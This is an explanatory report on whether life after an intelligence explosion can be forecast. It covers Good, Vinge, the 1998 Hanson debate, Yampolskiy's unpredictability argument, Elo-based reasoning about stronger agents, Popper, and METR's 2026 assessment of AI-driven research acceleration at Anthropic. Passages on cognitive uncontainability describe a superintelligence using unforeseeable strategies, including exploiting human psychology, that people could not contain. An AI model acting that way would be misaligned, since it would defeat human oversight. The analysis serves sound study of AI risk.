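# Forecasting Life After an Intelligence Explosion, and Knowing the Past From the Other Side of It

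## What is an intelligence explosion, and what about the world after it is said to be unpredictable?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems build better AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. The usual end point of an explosion is superintelligence, an intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. "Singularity" is an older and looser name for the same change, and many people who use it also claim that nobody living before the change can say what the world will be like after it.

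That further claim is called the event horizon thesis, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which light cannot escape. According to the thesis, the world after superintelligence is unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier changes were not. Nobody in 1700 could have described 1900, so the thesis has to involve more than ordinary ignorance of the future, and writers disagree about how much more. In this report, "the transition" means the period in which an intelligence explosion happens and changes the world, and "before" and "afterwards" mean before and after that period.

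### The loop and the wall

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's argument at length. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, the new machine could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

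Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", which is too strong. That the machine could design a better one comes close to being true by definition. The speed does not. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last. If the first redesign takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before it, the whole endless series fits into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If every redesign takes two years, capability doubles every two years, which is quick but is also what computer chips did for decades. And if each redesign takes longer than the last, because designers find the easy improvements first, growth slows down even though the loop is still turning. In continuous form, with *I* for capability and *c* for a constant:

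$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{k}$$

The equation gives runaway growth when *k* is above 1, steady exponential growth when *k* is exactly 1, and slower growth when *k* is below 1. Physical limits would stop a real runaway well short of infinity. The dispute over whether there will be an explosion is therefore largely about *k*, and the passage from Good contains no estimate of it.

The economist Robin Hanson made this point in 1998. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the returns to more schooling eventually drop. Computers made engineers far more productive without making chips improve any faster, because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better at them. These are fair examples of *k* being about 1 or lower. In all of them, though, humans remained the slow part of the process, so they are limited evidence about a loop in which machines do all the work. Good's date,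 unlike his loop, has already proved wrong. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation he remembered having with John von Neumann, who had died the year before, about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed, Ulam wrote, to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved, as 1/*x* is at zero. Ulam was describing how much life would change, and his sentence included nothing about machines smarter than people or whether anyone could predict the change.

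Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined these ideas at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued that it would then speed up progress as Good had described, and that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

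The "opaque wall" across the future in Vinge's essay is an observation about writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology may do. Vinge reported that they had once been able to set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable in the near future. This is evidence that plausible stories about the future are hard to write. Showing a limit on what anyone can know takes a further argument, and Vinge's was mostly an analogy in which people are to the new minds as animals are to people.

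Vinge also made the claim at different strengths in different years. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived in Elon University's database of old predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply to his critics, said only that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". A single well-grounded forecast about the world afterwards would refute the 1995 claim, whereas the 1998 claim is compatible with many such forecasts, and few people would dispute it. Even the 1993 essay leaned towards the milder view in places. Vinge suggested there that the best guesses about the world to come would come from thinking about minds different in kind from ours, not merely faster, which implies that he did not consider that world completely unpredictable.

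### Several claims under one word

Vinge's 1998 reply came out of an organised exchange, which Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument followed on an email list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used his comment to complain that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author on different days. He separated three claims:

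- **Verticality**: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: minds much smarter than human ones come to exist.
- **Unpredictability**: people before that point cannot know what comes after it.

Vinge seemed to hold all three. Bostrom was "not at all sure" of the third even if the first two were true, and he regretted that some people had built it into the definition, where it acted as a mental block. A year earlier, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had shown a problem with that definition. If the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it happens depends on who is looking and when, which is odd for a historical event. Anyone who made one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence would have no singularity ahead of them, even if computing power were exploding around them.

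In practice, too, one of the three claims can be true without the others. Bostrom thought that molecular manufacturing, the building of objects from individual molecules, would make technology advance very fast by the standards of the 1990s even if nobody had built a superintelligence. The philosopher Max More, another of the thirteen, argued that a superintelligence could exist without such rapid progress. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would still need money, the cooperation of slower people and firms, and experiments that it could not speed up. Unpredictability requires neither of the other two. Alexander Chislenko, also writing in 1998, remarked that most people had already reached the point where they could not predict the future, since nobody had a working model of where the existing mix of people and machines was heading.

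Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, sorted writers differently in 2007, into three schools: "accelerating change", which he linked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; "event horizon", which is Vinge's; and "intelligence explosion", which is Good's. This sorting is useful because the boldest members of the first school say the future *is* predictable. They think technology follows curves smooth enough to date coming inventions. The word "singularity" is often used for both this view and Vinge's, but the two conflict. Someone contradicts themselves if they extend a curve of computing power to the end of the century and also say that nothing can be known once machines overtake people a few decades from now.

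Someone can accept Good's loop without accepting the event horizon thesis. An intelligence explosion is a process, while the thesis is about what people can know beforehand about its result. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development supports the idea of an explosion, but it bears on the thesis only with a further argument for why fast-improving machines should make the result impossible to predict.

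### What counts as a prediction

Whether something is unpredictable depends on what counts as predicting it. The physicist Michael Nielsen offered a definition in the 1998 exchange. Some events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but he said that predicting most things means giving some possible futures higher probabilities than others. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who looked at the available information could give a Clinton win a very high probability.

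On this definition, calling the world afterwards unpredictable means that, given everything we know now, the possible answers to every question about it are equally likely. This is an extreme claim, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous.

In this definition, "equally likely" makes sense only once someone has fixed the question and its list of answers. Whether human beings survive has two answers, or fifty if one counts the ways in which they might. The standard for predictability is also very low, since odds of 51 to 49 meet it, so it helps to measure how well a forecaster does. The Brier score takes the probability a forecaster gave to an event, subtracts it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower is better. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question with 50% always scores 0.25. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong,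 and therefore beats the first person if they are right more than 65% of the time. The event horizon thesis then becomes the claim, checkable in principle, that no method available before the explosion does better on questions about the world afterwards than giving every answer equal odds. The scores come too late to help anyone now, so the case for or against the thesis has to rest on arguments and on how forecasters have done with smaller changes.

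It also has to be made question by question, because the things one might want to predict differ a great deal:

- physical limits (will anything send a signal faster than light?)
- economic patterns (will scarce things still have prices?)
- institutions (will there be states, courts and property titles?)
- values (what will the people or machines in charge want?)
- daily life (how will someone spend an ordinary Tuesday?)
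- particular events (who will hold which office, and in what year?)

Nielsen was confident about the first item on the list. He was openly unsure about social, political and economic institutions, and pointed out that they are hard to forecast even in our present society. There is no reason to expect every item to be equally predictable, since a person can be nearly certain that the speed of light will hold and have no idea what daily life will be like.

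All of this concerns what people before the transition can predict. What people after it, if there are any, can find out about the past is a separate question. They will have to rely on retrodiction, which means inferring past events from the evidence those events left. They will have documents, buildings, bones and data, and perhaps far better tools for reading them, but they won't be able to recover anything that left no trace. We have no traces of their world, only theories and trends. The two popular images have different implications for looking back. An opaque wall blocks the view from both sides, while the horizon of a black hole keeps light from getting out but lets it fall in, so someone inside could still see the stars for a while.

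### Where matters stand in late 2026

Good's loop was a thought experiment for most of its history, but in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in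 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, that the uncertainty range for the speedup was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The doubling is less certain than it sounds. Lorica notes that the estimate moves between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a real speed-up is not enough to determine *k*, because the early part of an intelligence explosion and a one-off gain from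 a very good tool would both look like this.

Anthropic has gone further than METR by saying that it has met a threshold for AI-driven research, which is set out in its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic says does not seem close. The second is a pace of improvement that fits two years of baseline progress into one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. This pace counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. In an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything observed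 in current models.

So the announcement is itself a forecast, and outsiders have little means of judging it, since Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Eight days earlier, the company had admitted in an addition to the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, Zinner reports, the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. Vinge guessed in 1993 that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers involved. What has happened so far is much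 milder, but the people closest to the research have had trouble saying how fast it was accelerating even a few months earlier, and predicting where it leads is harder.

Another group of researchers thinks the speed of the laboratories is the wrong thing to watch. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which are transformative and general-purpose but still "normal" technologies. They contrasted this with the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as Anthropic's amended prospectus, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may transform society, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set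 the pace more than progress in capabilities. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence would remove all human and organisational obstacles, which they attribute to AI chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years.

METR's finding does not refute them, because METR looked for bottlenecks in AI research at one company, while Kapoor and his co-authors mean the bottlenecks that come after the research, in hospitals, courts, firms and ministries. Believers in an explosion disagree with them about whether those later bottlenecks would remain once machines can do the work of the people who staff the institutions. Narayanan (2026) partly concedes the point in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference address from July. He holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, the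 current name for Good's loop. He also denies that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. With that proviso, the normal-technology view is mainly a forecast that the transition will be slow or will not come, and it is less informative about what the world would be like after a fast one.

A slow spread would not make the outcome foreseeable either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Electricity took decades to reach most homes and factories, and people watching the first power stations still could not have listed what it would do there. But they had those decades to notice their mistakes and revise their expectations, and a transition that took only a year or two would not give people that time.

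## Does a gap in intelligence make the world after it unknowable?

Vinge thought that we could not understand minds much better than ours, or the world they ran, however long we had to study them. He had the idea while trying to write a story. It was his main reason for the wall, though a fast transition would also leave people little time to correct their expectations.

### The novelist and the goldfish

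Early in his career, Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent through a link to a computer. He then tried to write something like the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but the science-fiction editor John Campbell rejected it. LessWrong's *Vinge law*, an entry on a forum for writing about reasoning and AI, reproduces Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only when they are children, disguised or senile. Yudkowsky later made it a rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart.

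Writers can get around parts of this rule. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose, so speed is easy to fake. Success is also easy to fake, since the author decides who wins. But the author cannot supply the winning idea if nobody of the author's ability would have had it. It is therefore much harder to describe how a superior mind gets its results than to say what the results are.

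Vinge also called the rise of humans within the animal kingdom the closest analogy to what was coming, in a *Wired* interview that Kelly (2010) reprints in *Singular Visionary*. He gave a fuller version in a 2012 interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. He said earlier inventions had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand those consequences once they arrived. Someone could explain the twenty-first century to a time-traveling Mark Twain in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

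This tests whether someone can follow an explanation, but the event horizon thesis is about what people can predict, and one ability often exists without the other. Twain could have followed an account of the internet without having been able to foresee it. A dog may know roughly when its owner will be home and know nothing about the job she is coming home from. So even if superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish, it doesn't follow that people could predict nothing about it.

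A mind that was only faster would not put anyone in the goldfish's position either. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for a difference in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He admitted it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he expected the new minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem.

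The copying and merging of minds is the best of Vinge's reasons, because it identifies a particular way in which present concepts could fail. When people ask about the future, they often assume separate, countable persons who remain the same from one day to the next. It is unclear how to apply the rule of one person, one vote to a mind that makes a thousand copies of itself before an election and merges them the day after, or who owes a debt once the debtor and the creditor have become one mind. Vinge thought that even the usual ideas of good and evil depend on minds being isolated, with only narrow channels between them.

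Still, Vinge was predicting that minds will be able to copy and merge, and he drew consequences from that. He drew more in a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to his critics. The essay compared the coming minds to bacteria, which pass genes to one another across very different types, and to business corporations, which merge and split and often preserve what the losers knew. He inferred that competition afterwards might be less a matter of life and death than it is among animals. He presented this as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley face beside it, but it is a fairly detailed forecast.

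Yudkowsky, who also took part in the 1998 exchange and was then more extreme than Vinge, answered the question "What will life be like after the Singularity?" with "Mu", a reply from Zen Buddhism that rejects a question because it assumes something false. He argued that people who ask it picture the world they know with one change. But the familiar background comes from evolution, physics at the human scale and the dealings of mortals with one another, and he expected none of these to survive. He therefore said that anyone who wanted to argue about life afterwards should be able to program the argument into an AI that starts as a blank slate.

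The test is a good way to expose hidden premises, but even Yudkowsky did not follow "Mu" as a ban on prediction. In the same comment he predicted that human bodies and society would "evaporate", and imagined the Earth and Sun reshaped into computing elements. He then wrote *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, which began as a response to the exchange. He called it a series of "educated guesses" about life afterwards. In the following decade he settled on a more careful view that keeps the correct part of the novelist's rule.

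### A proof about decisions

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave that rule its most formal statement. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof by contradiction, a form of argument that assumes the opposite of the conclusion and derives an impossibility from it. It has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
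3. Someone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument works only if "the decisions" in step 1 means all of them. A club player can guess a grandmaster's next move, or even nine moves out of ten, without being a grandmaster. So the proof shows that people will fail to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions, but not how many or whether those are the important ones.

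Step 3 also has to be restricted to predictors who rely on their own reasoning. Someone who had read a superintelligence's plans could predict its decisions without being clever. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running it, so *Vinge's Principle* refers to predicting the moves "without machine aid". The article is from Arbital, a site of reference articles on AI safety to which Yudkowsky was the main contributor.

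*What is Vinge's principle?*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety, further limits the point to "rich" domains, meaning those too complicated for the weaker party to play perfectly. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense. A careful child can play it as well as a superintelligence can, so the child can narrow the machine's next move down to one square or a few equally good ones. A chess player's next move is also predictable when only one legal move gets the king out of check.

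Yampolskiy accepts most of this. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even when we know its final goals, but he adds that we can still make statistical predictions that are better than random. Nielsen counts it as prediction whenever people have grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others, so by his definition this concession gives up the event horizon thesis. LessWrong's entry on the thesis gives the same argument for it and identifies the same flaw, which is that if we can tell what a superintelligence's goals will be, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, whatever its method.

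Some of the other limits Yampolskiy cites apply to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, so they don't depend on a gap in intelligence. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce a given output. Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility" is the idea that the only way to learn what certain processes do is to run them. These limits still allow rougher forecasts. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that people can predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems by ignoring the small-scale detail.

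Physics limits how well any mind can predict the future. According to AI Impacts, a research group, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to a couple of centimetres, which is about the width of a disk. From then on, a superintelligence could predict the ball's path no better than a child could. Where the future depends on processes like this one, a superintelligence would be as ignorant of it as people are.

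### What a weak player knows about a strong one

In chess, someone can be unable to name the moves and still be nearly certain of the result. Chess organisations give players numerical ratings, and the Elo system converts the difference between two ratings, *D*, into the stronger player's expected score, *E*, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For equal players, *D* is 0 and *E* is 50%. If one player is 400 points stronger, that player's *E* is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. At 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

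An observer weaker than either player needs only their two ratings to forecast the result, and could be 99% confident of it. Naming the moves is far harder. If the observer had a 90% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, independently of the others, the chance of getting all forty right in a forty-move game would be about 1.5% (0.9 to the power of 40). The few moves they missed would probably include the ones that decided the game.

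This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, which LessWrong's article of that name defines as being less confident about a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. In a 2008 essay that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described it as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that the surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. In chess, this is roughly right for the moves but backwards for the results, since a bigger gap makes the score easier to predict.

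However, unpredictable moves are no reason to expect a player to win. Confidence in the result has to come from evidence of the player's strength. IBM's programmers could not have predicted the moves of their program Deep Blue, yet Arbital's *Deep Blue* records that it lost 4–2 to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and did not win a match against him until 1997. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, from the same guide as the entry on Vinge's principle, describes an imaginary opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. Those moves are as hard to predict as a champion's, but nobody would expect them to turn out surprisingly well.

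A chess rating is good evidence of a player's strength because it summarises many games against rated opponents. There is no comparable record for running a civilisation, so people would have to infer a superintelligence's strength there from its performance on other tasks, such as mathematics, engineering or persuasion. They could be fairly confident that it would beat them at similar tasks, but less confident that it would succeed at something nobody has ever done.

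### When the goals are unknown

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, because they had built it to prefer winning positions. Without that knowledge, strength is a poor guide to the result. Take the player who is 800 points stronger and suppose that the observer gives a probability *p* that it wants to win, and otherwise thinks it wants to lose and will manage to do so 99 times in 100. Its expected score is then

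$$0.99\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)$$

When *p* is 0.9, this is about 89%. When *p* is 0.5, it is 50%, the same forecast the observer would have made for two equal players without looking up their ratings. In that case, the ratings support only a forecast that the game will be lopsided, not a forecast of who will win.

This means that a large gap in intelligence makes some things about the world afterwards easier to forecast. The agent in charge can probably cure a disease or win a war, so the main uncertainty is what it wants. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff thought that people might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. That worked for Deep Blue, but it works less well for a neural network, which acquires its behaviour in training and has no line of code where a programmer specified what it should want.

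Even someone who knows a superintelligence's goal can predict only part of the world that results. A spectator who knows a chess program's goal can predict who will win, but not which pieces will be left on the board, because the goal doesn't specify them. Similarly, someone who knew only that a superintelligence had the goal of ending all disease could expect disease to end, but could say little about where people would live or how they would spend an ordinary day, except where those things affected the goal. Bostrom raised a related difficulty in 1998. Someone who knows that the future will contain as much pleasure as possible may still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would achieve that, or to imagine what being there would feel like.

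The chess example also depends on known rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot fully imagine its possible actions. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not knock the board over. The article reserves the term "strong uncontainability" for an agent that knows facts we don't and uses them in strategies we could not recognise beforehand as successful.

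Yampolskiy reproduces Arbital's arguments for and against the view that a superintelligence would be uncontainable in this strong sense. One argument for it is that people from the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, even though both were human. Another is that human psychology is complicated, and past discoveries of ways to exploit it have often been surprising. The argument against it is that people understand some domains well enough to be confident about what cannot happen in them. For example, they understand chemistry and the molecular physics behind it, so they can expect that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

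The answer probably differs between domains, and it matters more for predicting an agent's side effects than for predicting its success. An agent that can do things nobody has thought of is more likely to get what it wants, but an observer who has considered only the part of the world where the agent's goal lies can't predict what will happen to the rest.

Even if we knew nothing about an agent's goals, we could still draw some conclusions. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. They could infer from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that somebody had designed it well and that it carried energy efficiently. But reasoning backwards from a finished object is easier than forecasting one. To predict the cables, they would have to assume that most goals require large amounts of energy and that the machine's builders had found no better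 way of moving it.

All of this concerns a single strong player. If the opponent is equally strong, *D* is 0 again, and a weak observer can't predict the moves or the winner, but can still expect neither side to give away its queen for nothing. When many agents interact, the outcome may be one that none of them wanted, as when an arms race leaves every side poorer and no safer. A forecaster would therefore need to know everyone's goals and also have a theory of how the agents interact, like those that economists and evolutionary biologists try to provide.

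Hanson had written a paper in that style, and in July 1998 he offered it as an example of predictions "derived from first principles" about behaviour after a singularity. On the same mailing list, Dan Clemmensen praised the reasoning but objected that Hanson had started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motivations of the superintelligence. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine Hanson's method, because good evidence for the assumptions would resolve it.

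### The argument over the goldfish

Hanson replied more directly to Vinge in the exchange he organised that summer. He denied that creatures fall into a single ranking in which each is incomprehensible to all those well below it. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, from much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, however simple the subject. Some very stupid computer programs, by contrast, can take in most things if someone explains them in enough detail.

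People are on the general side of that line, so Hanson thought their grasp of a better mind depends mainly on how much they know about minds. Groups can manage a subject too big for one person, as they already manage systems that no member fully understands. He allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think these couldn't be explained to us. He thought our vision of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

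The goldfish analogy fails because this is a relevant difference between goldfish and people, but there could still be a further line above us. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 post on Hanson's side of the argument, mentions that older researchers in the sciences of mind complain of each generation reinventing the same concepts under new names. According to the post, someone who believes in incomprehensible minds must hold that this happens because minds like ours cannot understand the important concepts. The post counts this against the belief. But we would also expect a field to keep reinventing the same concepts if the missing ones really were out of reach, so the observation gives little support to either side.

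Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, argued that no further line separates humans from a superintelligence. In the theory of computation, a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. People with pencil and paper seem able to do this, and Sullivan found it hard to see what problems in the universe such creatures could not comprehend, apart from why it exists at all. A superintelligence might differ from us as a fast computer with a large memory differs from a slow one with a small memory, but not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He concluded that it could do nothing that a broad-minded person could not understand "given time and data".

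The time and data required are a serious problem. A person who performs one operation a second would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion operations a second does in one second, and by then the forecast would be useless. The person might also complete every step without seeing why the procedure worked. Universality guarantees that people could carry out the computation, but not that they would understand it, let alone predict its result in time. Another contributor to the list, who also thought superintelligences were comprehensible in principle, conceded that the detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it came, and compared the problem to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day.

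The same contributor gave a stronger version of Vinge's worry, reading him as afraid of "being unable to imagine possibilities at all" rather than just of being wrong about the future, which is nothing new. Someone who cannot list the possible answers cannot assign probabilities to them, so Nielsen's definition cannot be applied. The natural remedy is to add an entry for "something nobody has thought of" and give it a large probability. A forecaster can still hold that the remaining answers are not all equally likely.

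Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with animals. Insects don't understand people, but their instincts amount to a crude model of a world that includes people. A butterfly flees from large moving animals, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model of a human as a possible threat is right at the level of detail that matters to it. Ants, lice and cockroaches do well around people. Finney thought we might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far above ours.

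His argument is a good answer to the claim that a much weaker mind can predict nothing, but it offers less reassurance. Insects got their model from natural selection, through enormous numbers of deaths, and we don't count the animals whose models failed because they died out. The dodo had no fear of people, and sailors and the animals they brought wiped it out within about a century. People before the transition have not had generations of contact with superintelligence in which to develop good instincts about it.

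Vinge noted in his replies that most doubters in earlier conversations had questioned whether anyone could build a machine as smart as a person, while the commentators of 1998 mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He fell back on the mild form of the claim, that progress would become harder to understand, which he thought "still very credible". On the goldfish, he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

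Vinge also sketched a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. The self-aware part of a person is probably a small part of what goes on in the brain. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than ours but rely on a vastly better unconscious to make its decisions. From the outside, it would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. The sketch is only a conjecture, but it counts against the strong claim because Vinge offered it as one way superintelligence might turn out.

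Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for clever people, and that Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried to look past it. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not quite do that, but he replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, because speculation could save lives only if some guesses were better than others. Bostrom had similarly written that anyone who really believed the outcome was totally unpredictable would have no reason to try to steer it.

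Vinge later used stronger wording. After he left his university post, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the change was "intrinsically unknowable" to anyone living before it. In the 2012 interview with Lightspeed he again called it unintelligible, but he mentioned an objection from a friend in robotics. The friend had said that the new world would be intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who had raised their own intelligence could understand that world. On that view, the limit on what can be known would move as people or their machines improved, which is some comfort to people living through the transition but doesn't help forecasters who have to work before it starts.

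Later statements like these added no new argument for the strong claim, and Vinge's earlier arguments support a narrower one. People before the transition should not expect to name the inventions and strategies that much better minds will use to get their way, and they may lack the concepts for some of them. If minds can copy and merge, some questions about persons and property may have no answer in the form people now ask them. Some outcomes can still be more likely than others, and Bostrom and Nielsen both offered forecasts, about expansion into space and about physical limits, that do not depend on outthinking anyone.

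In a message of September 7, 1998, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the real disagreement was now about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that we can hardly picture what our descendants will become if they survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years. But Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson found no analysis in Vinge's replies explaining why it would come so fast.

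## Would rapid change and new knowledge defeat forecasting by themselves?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have shown, "for strictly logical reasons", that nobody can predict the future course of human history. His argument doesn't assume minds better than ours, so if it works, people could never have foreseen the world after the transition, however intelligent the machines turned out to be.

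### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

Popper used "historicism" for theories that claim to find the laws of history and to predict its next stages from them, as Marx predicted that capitalism would break down into socialism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an online essay on the book, recounts that by 1935 Popper had concluded only that this was a fruitless method. The claimed refutation came later. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives it in five steps:

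1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Popper found step 2 convincing in itself, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discoveries today would already have made them. He admitted this was not a proof but said he had a formal one elsewhere.

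Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and we don't know now, then we don't know it, but the definition doesn't show that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a teacher could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The article concedes, however, that past surprises make further ones likely. Experience therefore supports step 2 well enough for forecasting, even if logic alone does not establish it.

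The move to step 3 is weaker. One unpredictable influence on history doesn't make all of it unpredictable. Nobody in 1957 could have listed the discoveries of the next forty years, but anyone with the birth records could have estimated how many forty-year-olds there would be in 1997. Popper himself made an exception for theories, including some in economics, that predict what will happen under stated conditions. Forecasts about the world after an intelligence explosion usually have this form ("if machines can do all research, then..."). But McDonough's example of a permitted forecast concerns the effect of a precisely described tax cut over the next twelve months, and nobody can describe the conditions of the transition that precisely.

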